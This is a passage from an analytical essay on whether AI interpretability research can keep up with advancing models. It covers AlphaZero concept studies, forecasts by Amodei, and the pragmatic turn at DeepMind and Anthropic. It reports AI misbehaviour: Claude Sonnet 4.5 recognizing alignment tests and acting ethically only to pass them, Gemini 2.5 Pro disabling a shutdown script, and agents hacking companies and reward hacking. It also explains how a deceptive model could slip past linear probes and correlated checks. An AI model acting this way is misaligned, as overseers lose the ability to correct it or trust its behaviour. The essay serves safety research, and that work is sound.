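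For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then improved rapidly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the study's longer preprint, reports that by step 64,000 a probe halfway through the network could account for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. When the researchers used the concepts to predict the network's own estimate of who was winning, material (the total value of the pieces) and space had an effect by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to have an effect only after step 8,000, and became much more important from step 32,000 onwards.

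AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the share of its preferences going to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between saved copies of the network before seeing the other results. The copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought this was because it valued the pieces accurately. He thought the next 32,000 steps mainly improved its handling of king safety. McGrath and colleagues compare this burst of learning to the rapid shifts other researchers have seen in language models.

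A map of the network at step 16,000 would have been badly out of date by step 64,000, as we would expect from the analogy with science. But the researchers could update it without new methods. They could define king safety in advance, train a new probe for it at each stage, and see it as soon as it appeared. This worked because people already had the concept, and nobody can write a function for a concept that no person has thought of.

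The probes also find only correlations, so the network might contain something that merely goes along with king safety, or might represent king safety without using it. They barely detected some concepts, especially ones about pawns. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm that splits activations into recurring patterns without reference to human concepts, and most of the patterns it found in the later layers remained unexplained. Those layers were an obvious place to look for chess knowledge that people don't have.

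### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched two of the network's later layers. It first compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those on the same number of positions from human games. In one of the layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of activity and the human games produced 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games did not.

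To find individual concepts, they chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the list for a rejected line, they looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, such that

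v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the concept's strength in that position. The concept therefore had to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not already know them. They counted a version as not knowing a concept if it chose the mature version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the cases they illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved the earlier version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. So networks, too, can need far less training to learn a concept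 from examples than to discover it. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns in human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved a new set. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

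| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. After the teaching, the grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen. After studying this and three other examples, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles on the same concept, having solved none of the first four.

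These numbers are very small, and one of the four players solved only one more puzzle than before. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who attempted the second set of puzzles without the teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from that set being easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for strange moves, but think this is less likely because these players already look for such moves all the time. They call the result a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has discovered. It can't show what proportion they could learn, because the researchers tested only concepts they had already taught to another network.

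*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that after the teaching, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. The researchers suspect that familiar strategies interfered. Chess players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and AlphaZero readily breaks such rules. Kuhn described established scientists resisting a new paradigm for similar reasons.

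The grandmasters also learned to use concepts that nobody can yet put into words. The method does not produce a written description, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of a single concept have in common. They add that any description in ordinary language would make a new concept sound like existing ones. Similarly, when researchers label features in language models with short English phrases, a familiar-sounding phrase could hide what is new. The chess concepts also fall short of mapping, which requires an explanation of what a structure does.

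Chess makes this easier than it would be with a dangerous AI. The rules are fixed, everyone agrees on what winning means, and the researchers could check each answer against a player far better than any human. Someone who finds an unfamiliar concept in a model that runs a company's computers has no comparable way to check it, and may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. The chess researchers also had plenty of time, and first described their results in October 2023, about six years after AlphaZero learned the game. A determined team could surely have done it faster, but a new frontier model would probably have several successors within six years.

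## The case that understanding can catch up

Six years fits the forecast of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would bet strongly on the field being able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He also feared that AI powerful enough to make this essential would arrive first.

### A scan for AI models

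Amodei calls his goal an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan the inside of a new model and have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They would then train the model further to fix the problem and scan it again to see whether the fix had worked.

Scans have to stay separate from training if they are to serve as an independent check, as Amodei wants. Machine learning researchers keep some examples out of training for the same reason and use them only to check the result, since a model can do well on examples it has practised without having learned the general skill. Similarly, if developers trained a model directly to produce good scans, it might learn to look harmless inside without becoming harmless. Even scanning a model many times during one training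 run, and changing the training after each scan, would gradually weaken the test.

Amodei's optimism came from recent results. Researchers could now pick out millions of concepts in a large model and trace how it got from one to another, which nobody could do a year earlier. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But researchers had found only about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more. If he was right, they had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

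He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so on his own figures the scan would probably come at least two years too late. He proposed three ways to gain time:

- More people should work on interpretability, at rival companies as well as in universities. He particularly wanted neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.
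- Governments should make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He opposed making scans compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for.
- The United States should restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He believed this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on interpretability before building the most powerful AI.

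A two-year lead would barely cover the smallest gap between his forecasts, and the largest gap is about nine years. He also doubted that companies would slow down, even within democracies, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

Anthropic's target was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least two years before the earliest date he would bet on. His forecast could still be right if Anthropic misses that target.

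### The target in December 2026

Anthropic has only weeks left to meet its target if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and about a year if it means the end. It doesn't look close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. These limitations don't strictly rule out meeting the target, since a tool could detect most problems and still miss the worst ones. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile turned to more immediate safety work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), likewise writes of an "intellect we don't fully understand" in *An Alien Mind*.

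It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the target. Nobody can work out what share of a model's problems a tool detects without knowing how many problems there are. Researchers can plant faults in a model so that they know the total, but planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training.

By September 2026, Amodei had become more worried about time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He called on companies to slow the growth of capabilities, both for this reason and because OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. The evidence that persuaded him came from what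 AI systems had done to real computers, although in 2025 he had expected it to come from looking inside them.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause gives researchers more time before the public can use a model. It doesn't by itself stop the company from training stronger models, and Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting training.

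Amodei also argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, some of the most useful research can start only once capable models exist. Understanding would then have to lag behind capability at first, and the important question would be how fast it can catch up.

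### Olah's curve

According to an older argument, stronger models may be easier to understand. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, and stressed that the post was his own interpretation. Olah believed that with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron, researchers could turn a network back into something like readable computer code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system with tens of millions of lines, but it would be understandable and faithful to the network.

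The effort needed to catch up depends on how readability changes as models improve. Olah pictured readability starting high, falling, rising again and finally dropping.

Very simple models are the starting point. A linear regression that predicts a flat's rent from its floor area and distance from the city centre has one number for each input, so anyone can see how much an extra square metre adds to the predicted rent.

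The curve falls as models become more complex, so each improvement in this range should make a researcher's job harder. Olah thinks this happens because these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. For example, a weak image network might have no proper concept of a dog and might use a mixture of fur, grass and floppy shapes instead. That mixture is hard to name because people have no word for it.

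The curve then rises because a stronger network can represent dogs properly, and its concepts become crisper. If this is true of today's models, the same amount of work should explain more of each new model than of the last. In the backlog calculation, the number of newly mapped structures would rise with each generation even if no more researchers joined the field.

Olah expected the rise to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien, so that researchers would still find well-defined structures but struggle to say what they meant. The chess concepts that grandmasters partly learned from AlphaZero, and that nobody could put into words, fit this description well. Hubinger was more optimistic about models beyond human level. He thought the drop might occur only when people interpreted models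 unaided, and that people with AI assistance might keep up.

All of this was conjecture, and the evidence for it was thin. Hubinger's one example is Olah's finding that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. But InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, so if greater capacity made its concepts clearer, that capacity can't simply mean size. The two networks also had very different designs, and the later changes that Cammarata describes, which made InceptionV1's last layer readable, were changes of design too. The comparison therefore supports the idea that better networks can be more readable, but not that making a network larger will make it more readable.

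Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to found Anthropic and began to study language models. They found a few neurons with clear meanings, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. This is not what the curve would suggest, unless those models were still in the dip. Since the end of the dip is unspecified, almost any single result can be made to fit the curve. A proper test would compare many models of the same design but different strengths, using the same measure of readability.

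The horizontal axis is also a problem. "Human-level" made sense as a single point in 2019, when no system came close to it in most fields. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people in "domain after domain". One model could therefore have alien concepts in mathematics and ordinary human ones in cooking. If Olah was right, researchers should expect the most trouble in the fields where a model is strongest, which resembles Soares's worry about the sharp left turn.

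### Full access and cheap experiments

Eric Ho's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), published by Goodfire, makes a second argument for optimism, which doesn't depend on the curve. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it benefits if investors and customers believe the field will succeed, but readers can check most of Ho's reasons themselves.

Biologists have learned a great deal about living things from imperfect measurements. Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a model. They can also run it on the same prompt a thousand times, change a different activation each time, and then restore the model to its original state. Neuroscientists can't return a brain to exactly the same state to repeat an experiment. The Dallas experiment depended on being able to rerun a model with changed activations.

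Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, makes the same comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He is answering sceptics who think that the best models are bound to be unreadable, or that faithful explanations of them would be too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and should be much easier to understand than biological ones. This is only partly convincing, because nobody designed the computations that researchers need to explain. Potts concedes that current methods may not be good enough, and takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

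Complete data can also leave a system unexplained. In 1986 biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, and for decades afterwards they still could not predict much of its behaviour. Optimists make the fair point that the diagram showed which neurons were connected but not how strongly each one affected the next. With a neural network, researchers also have the connection strengths, called weights. But a large model has trillions of weights, and outsiders usually can't see them because companies keep those of their best models secret.

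Experiments that need few resources let researchers improve their methods quickly. During 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It measures how small changes in activations would affect later results and averages over many positions in many texts, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version that sorts activations into clusters, measures each cluster separately and mostly discards the noisy ones. It also incorporates a separate improvement, the R-lens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier method. They describe the work as preliminary, and they released the code so that others could use it immediately.

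### Has the field found its unit?

A science sometimes speeds up once researchers know its basic units. In 1961, biologists showed that cells read genes in groups of three letters, and they deciphered the first of the 64 possible groups. Within about five years they had deciphered nearly all of them.

Goodfire expects something similar because models seem to settle on structures that people can recognize. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models store numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. This works like a clock. On a dial with ten hours, a hand that starts at 7 and moves forward by 5 ends at 2, the last digit of 12. Nobody taught the models this method, but a person who knows how clocks work can follow it.

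It is less clear that the field has found its equivalent of the three-letter group, since it would probably not keep changing its basic unit if it had. Researchers began with neurons and moved on to features. Goodfire is also developing parameter decomposition, which divides up the weights instead of the activations. Cammarata, at the same company, argues that most neurons are understandable after all.

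Ho also compares interpretability tools to the microscope, an optical instrument that transformed biology. That history is less encouraging than he suggests, because people had microscopes for two centuries before they had the theory that made them useful against disease. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described bacteria in 1676, and Robert Koch did not show that a particular bacterium causes anthrax until 1876.

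Interpretability is still a small field and could grow quickly. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on it full time, so a few large companies could have doubled the field by hiring. More researchers would not guarantee a breakthrough, and Goodfire accepts that success is uncertain, but it is hard to argue that the field has already reached its limits.

### What understanding has been good for

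Potts disputes another complaint from sceptics, that interpretability has done little to improve AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method to see what an image classifier responds to, and built a better one as a result. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the usual architecture for language models. Potts also credits the study of how models keep track of word order with helping to make today's very long inputs possible.

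These examples help the field's reputation, but they also strengthen Soares's argument that understanding AI makes it more capable. He had named no results to support that argument. Olah had accepted in 2019 that his work would probably speed up capabilities. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this, because engineers who designed models deliberately would also know much more about how those models could fail. That bet depends on engineers changing how they work. If they take an occasional trick from interpretability and otherwise continue by trial and error, they gain capability without much of the safety.

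Potts admitted in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in safety. His example was an update that had made ChatGPT extremely flattering that spring. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour and changing its training and instructions, without identifying any circuit. Goodfire is more hopeful about the same case, noting that OpenAI's testers had felt something was "off" before the release and that better tools might have let them find out what. Anthropic has since weakened Potts's complaint by using interpretability to investigate real attacks by AI systems. But Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on hostile testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment, a plan that makes sense only if there is enough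 time for interpretability to mature.

### Growing faster and arriving in time

Understanding of AI could grow faster than AI advances and still not reach a sufficient level before AI becomes dangerous.

Suppose researchers have mapped a share s of the structures that matter. Each year, the number they have mapped grows by a factor a, and the number that matter grows by a factor b. After t years, the share they have mapped is

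s × (a/b)ᵗ

until it reaches 100%. If a is greater than b, understanding catches up eventually, however small s is. Let s be 1/32, about the same as the 3% implied by Amodei's figures, and suppose that researchers quadruple what they have mapped each year while the total doubles. The share then doubles every year and reaches 100% after five years. But if dangerous AI arrives after two years, they will have mapped only an eighth. Understanding has grown twice as fast as the thing it is trying to explain, and it is still too late.

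Most of the arguments for optimism concern the speed of understanding, while Amodei's fear is about how soon AI could become dangerous. In September 2026, he worried that a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Elsewhere, he estimates that powerful AI is likely if the trends linking computing power to ability continue for only another year or two. These dates are guesses, but they are much closer than 2030.

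The example also shows why he wants a slowdown. If developers stopped adding new structures after the second year and researchers kept quadrupling their output each year, the mapped share would rise from an eighth to a half in one year and to 100% in eighteen months, close to the "extra year or two" he asks for. The same pause would achieve much less if interpretability progressed more slowly. It would also achieve less if researchers needed ever more capable AI to do the mapping, because the slowdown would then slow their work too.

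The example uses invented numbers and is based on the assumption that people need to map every structure. But Amodei says that the race isn't all-or-nothing, and that every advance makes it easier to find a model's problems. If mapping the right eighth of the structures were enough to reveal that a model was deceiving its developers, the researchers in the example would be in time.

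## The case that partial understanding is enough

Many researchers now doubt that anyone needs to map most of the structures in a model. They want to know enough to catch a dangerous model or correct a faulty one, and they think mapping a small part of the model may be enough. If they are right, people could still do both even if the number of unmapped structures keeps growing for years.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

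Their favourite example comes from 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's alignment tests put a model in situations where it could misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

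Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. The best one came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the simplest version of the method, a₁ is the list of activations on a prompt that suggests a test, and a₂ is the list on one that suggests real use. The vector is the difference between them, and researchers subtract some multiple c of it from the activations h while the model works:

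v = a₁ − a₂, h(new) = h − cv

With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case as its main example. In that December 2025 post, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explain why their Google DeepMind team changed direction. The vector worked even though Anthropic's researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put enormous effort into, did not outperform the vector.

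The 8% figure is less solid than the conclusion that 0% was wrong. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe separating these from the effects of removing test awareness as a core difficulty. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which vector the researchers choose. The true rate could also be higher, because the vector they used only partly removed test awareness.

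### What DeepMind gave up

DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, both their own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with errors that show no sign of going away. Models also increasingly work through long written reasoning and calls to outside tools, and this whole process is much harder to reverse-engineer than the choice of one token. At the same time, models have become more interesting to study, because they now show hints of scheming and other behaviour that safety researchers used to discuss only in theory.

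The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values work that would help within two to five years, in case AI reaches human level that soon.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help make advanced AI safe, such as finding the hidden goals of a powerful future system. Nobody can test that directly yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task they can test today, such as finding a goal that colleagues have planted in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would change their minds about whether they were getting closer to the North Star. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations. That measure did not meet this standard, because the team improved the accuracy but could not say what any given level of it would let people do.

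The researchers also try the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. They once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the project without examining its activations.

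A proxy can also mislead. Nanda, Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail on a model that deceived people strategically.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

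Developers catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this works less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has seen the same trend and found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore needs monitors that inspect activations directly. It also needs interpretability to investigate real incidents and to anticipate how future training will affect its models' alignment.

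The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalize from their training. It no longer insists on starting from the smallest components, and some of its newer projects describe a model's thinking at higher levels of abstraction.

### Have the teams conceded the race?

DeepMind's team has largely given up on understanding models completely. Nanda, Smith and colleagues say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. They can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop, but they call it "one bet among several" and would judge it by its results on practical tasks. In July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he used to see interpretability as a small chance of an enormous benefit and had come to see it as a large chance of a medium one. He saw no way to understand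 AI deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy systems at or above human level.

Anthropic has conceded less, since none of Lindsey's reasons implies that full decomposition is impossible. But both teams now say they can do a lot for safety without it, so they have also changed their definition of success.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The commenter was more critical of other parts of AI safety, but saw the post as another step towards a field in which everyone "sure seems to have given up". Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and a third expected such improvements to greatly reduce risk even if nothing ever "solves" alignment.

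*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability tools take a lot of resources, and under DeepMind's approach they have to compete with simpler methods such as reading a model's answers. The research that survives this competition may not be the research that taught people the most about how models work.

DeepMind's main example partly supports the critics. Nanda, Smith and colleagues report that the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds proxy tasks helpful as a final check but not for guiding the research. DeepMind's team accepts that this approach suits Lindsey's group because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models. The team advises most researchers, however, to explore freely for about two weeks before looking for a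 task to test their findings on.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Nanda mostly hopes to use interpretability to find problems. A single well-documented case can prove that a model deceives people, and researchers can strengthen the evidence with further experiments. To prove that it never does, they would have to rule out every way it might deceive someone, including ways they haven't thought of. Nanda told Wiblin that people shouldn't expect any field of safety to provide that assurance. He still thinks that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful".

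Some invented numbers show how much a medium tool can do. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are deceptive, and that a scan raises the alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If it raises the alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive goes up from 10% to 64%, which is ample reason to investigate. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

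That is much better than 10%, but hardly good enough for a system that could do enormous damage. The 80% figure also usually comes from tests on kinds of deception that researchers already know how to produce. If the scan catches only 20% of the deception that occurs in practice, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.6%.

Proving that something has gone from a model is just as hard. Researchers once edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work found that if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. Nanda attributes this to the edit drowning out the old fact without deleting it. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part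 2*, tested methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks from models. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who relied on such a method could release a model's weights believing the model was harmless, and an attacker could then recover the knowledge.

### Studying AI like the weather

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks interpretability researchers have been studying models at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists and psychologists look for higher-level regularities in the systems they study. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere to predict the weather, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

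He also doubts that a short explanation of a large model could be accurate. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people need an explanation they can hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to use must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

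His other argument is based on the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for a single task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance.

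Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out what each neuron does. For example, researchers find a pattern that corresponds to honesty and strengthen or weaken it. He cites experiments in which models kept much of their behaviour after researchers removed entire layers, and takes this to suggest that the overall organization matters more than the parts. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 fits his approach well. DeepMind announced its change of direction about six months after his article.

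The comparison with the weather is limited, because forecasters know the physical laws that govern large masses of air and can check their predictions every day. Nobody has equivalent laws for language models, and a catastrophic action by a model may happen only once. Hendrycks's point about unusual cases also counts against his own proposal, because a single pattern for honesty compresses a model's behaviour even more than a circuit does.

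Cammarata's work on neurons supports the bottom-up approach, although he did not write it as a reply to Hendrycks. He finds that neurons have distinct jobs, unlike air molecules, which are interchangeable. He trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300 and could make sense of all of them. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds. He also explains why neurons can seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its responses might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but its history explains them.

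If Cammarata is right, Hendrycks gave up on understanding a model's parts too early. The idea is still disputed, though The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it has interested OpenAI's chief executive. Practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

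### How a partial tool can miss a new structure

Wiblin raised the main objection with Nanda. Even if researchers understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. A new model might also deceive people in a way that looks different inside.

A probe shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers have many examples of a model lying and telling the truth. They train a probe that multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w, adds up the results, and raises the alarm if the total is high enough:

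score = w · h

Suppose a later model has a new structure for deception, which adds activity of strength s in a direction u. The probe's score changes by s(w · u). If u is perpendicular to w, then w · u is zero, so the score doesn't change however strong the new activity is. A model has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a structure unrelated to the old one could easily leave the score almost unchanged.

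Developers can train a new probe for each model, which helps if the new model represents a familiar kind of deception along a different direction. But training requires labelled examples, and developers have none for kinds of deception that nobody has noticed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. These probes can monitor models efficiently as they work, which is valuable now that AI agents have hacked a company to find out how to cheat on a test. The probes would miss a model that learned to cheat without producing the signal.

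Some tools don't need a list of things to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation pattern in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these cases with other techniques.

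This partly answers the objection. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the first copy can describe thoughts the model never had, and that readers can't trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description. A new concept might also be impossible to put into words, as the chess grandmasters found with AlphaZero.

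A new behaviour may also depend on old structures. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after further training and found that the training reused functions that neurons already had. A tool built for those functions might therefore detect the new behaviour too. But a successor differs from the original model much more than a further-trained version does, so it could still contain structures that nobody has seen.

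### Several imperfect checks

Nanda's answer is to use many methods together. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Developers can test a model's behaviour, read its written reasoning, run probes on its activations and limit what it is able to do. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their failures are independent, all three miss only

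0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The independence matters enormously. Suppose that 10% of dangerous models have something in common that defeats every check, and that each check still misses 20% overall. Among the other 90% of models, each check then misses about 11%. If those remaining failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10.1%

That is more than twelve times as many as before, although no check has become worse. A fourth check of the same quality would hardly help, because the 10% would get past it too.

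Such common causes are easy to find. A model that recognizes a test can behave well, write innocent-looking reasoning and perhaps never activate the structures a probe is meant to detect. Wiblin raised this possibility with Nanda, and noted that it could affect both interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning. Several probes trained on the same examples of lying would share the gaps in those examples. Unlike an accident, a deceptive model might also search for holes in the checks. Training a model against one check could also teach it to evade others.

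The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence that different checks can have different weaknesses. The behavioural tests failed because the model recognized them as tests, and Lindsey's team could use the model's activations to correct for that weakness. When a second method confirms a finding, as in the audit of Opus 4.6, that is weaker evidence that the checks fail independently. It makes a false alarm less likely, but doesn't show whether both methods missed other problems.

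Developers could measure the overlap by planting many different faults in models and counting how often all their checks miss the same one. Published miss rates for each check alone don't show this overlap. But developers can plant only faults they have thought of, and all the checks are most likely to fail together on an unfamiliar structure. The value of combining checks therefore depends on how often new models develop such structures.

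## Whether new abilities arrive as separate structures

The argument that interpretability will fall behind is easiest to picture if each of a model's abilities has its own structure, which researchers have to find and explain. To check whether this is so, they can save copies of a model throughout training and compare each copy's internal structure with what it can do.

### Induction heads

The best evidence that new abilities arrive as separate structures is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that leads a model to follow "Ada" with "Quillfeather" because the full name appeared earlier in the text. The second head, called the induction head, uses the first head's record of which token came before which, so the circuit normally needs at least two layers.

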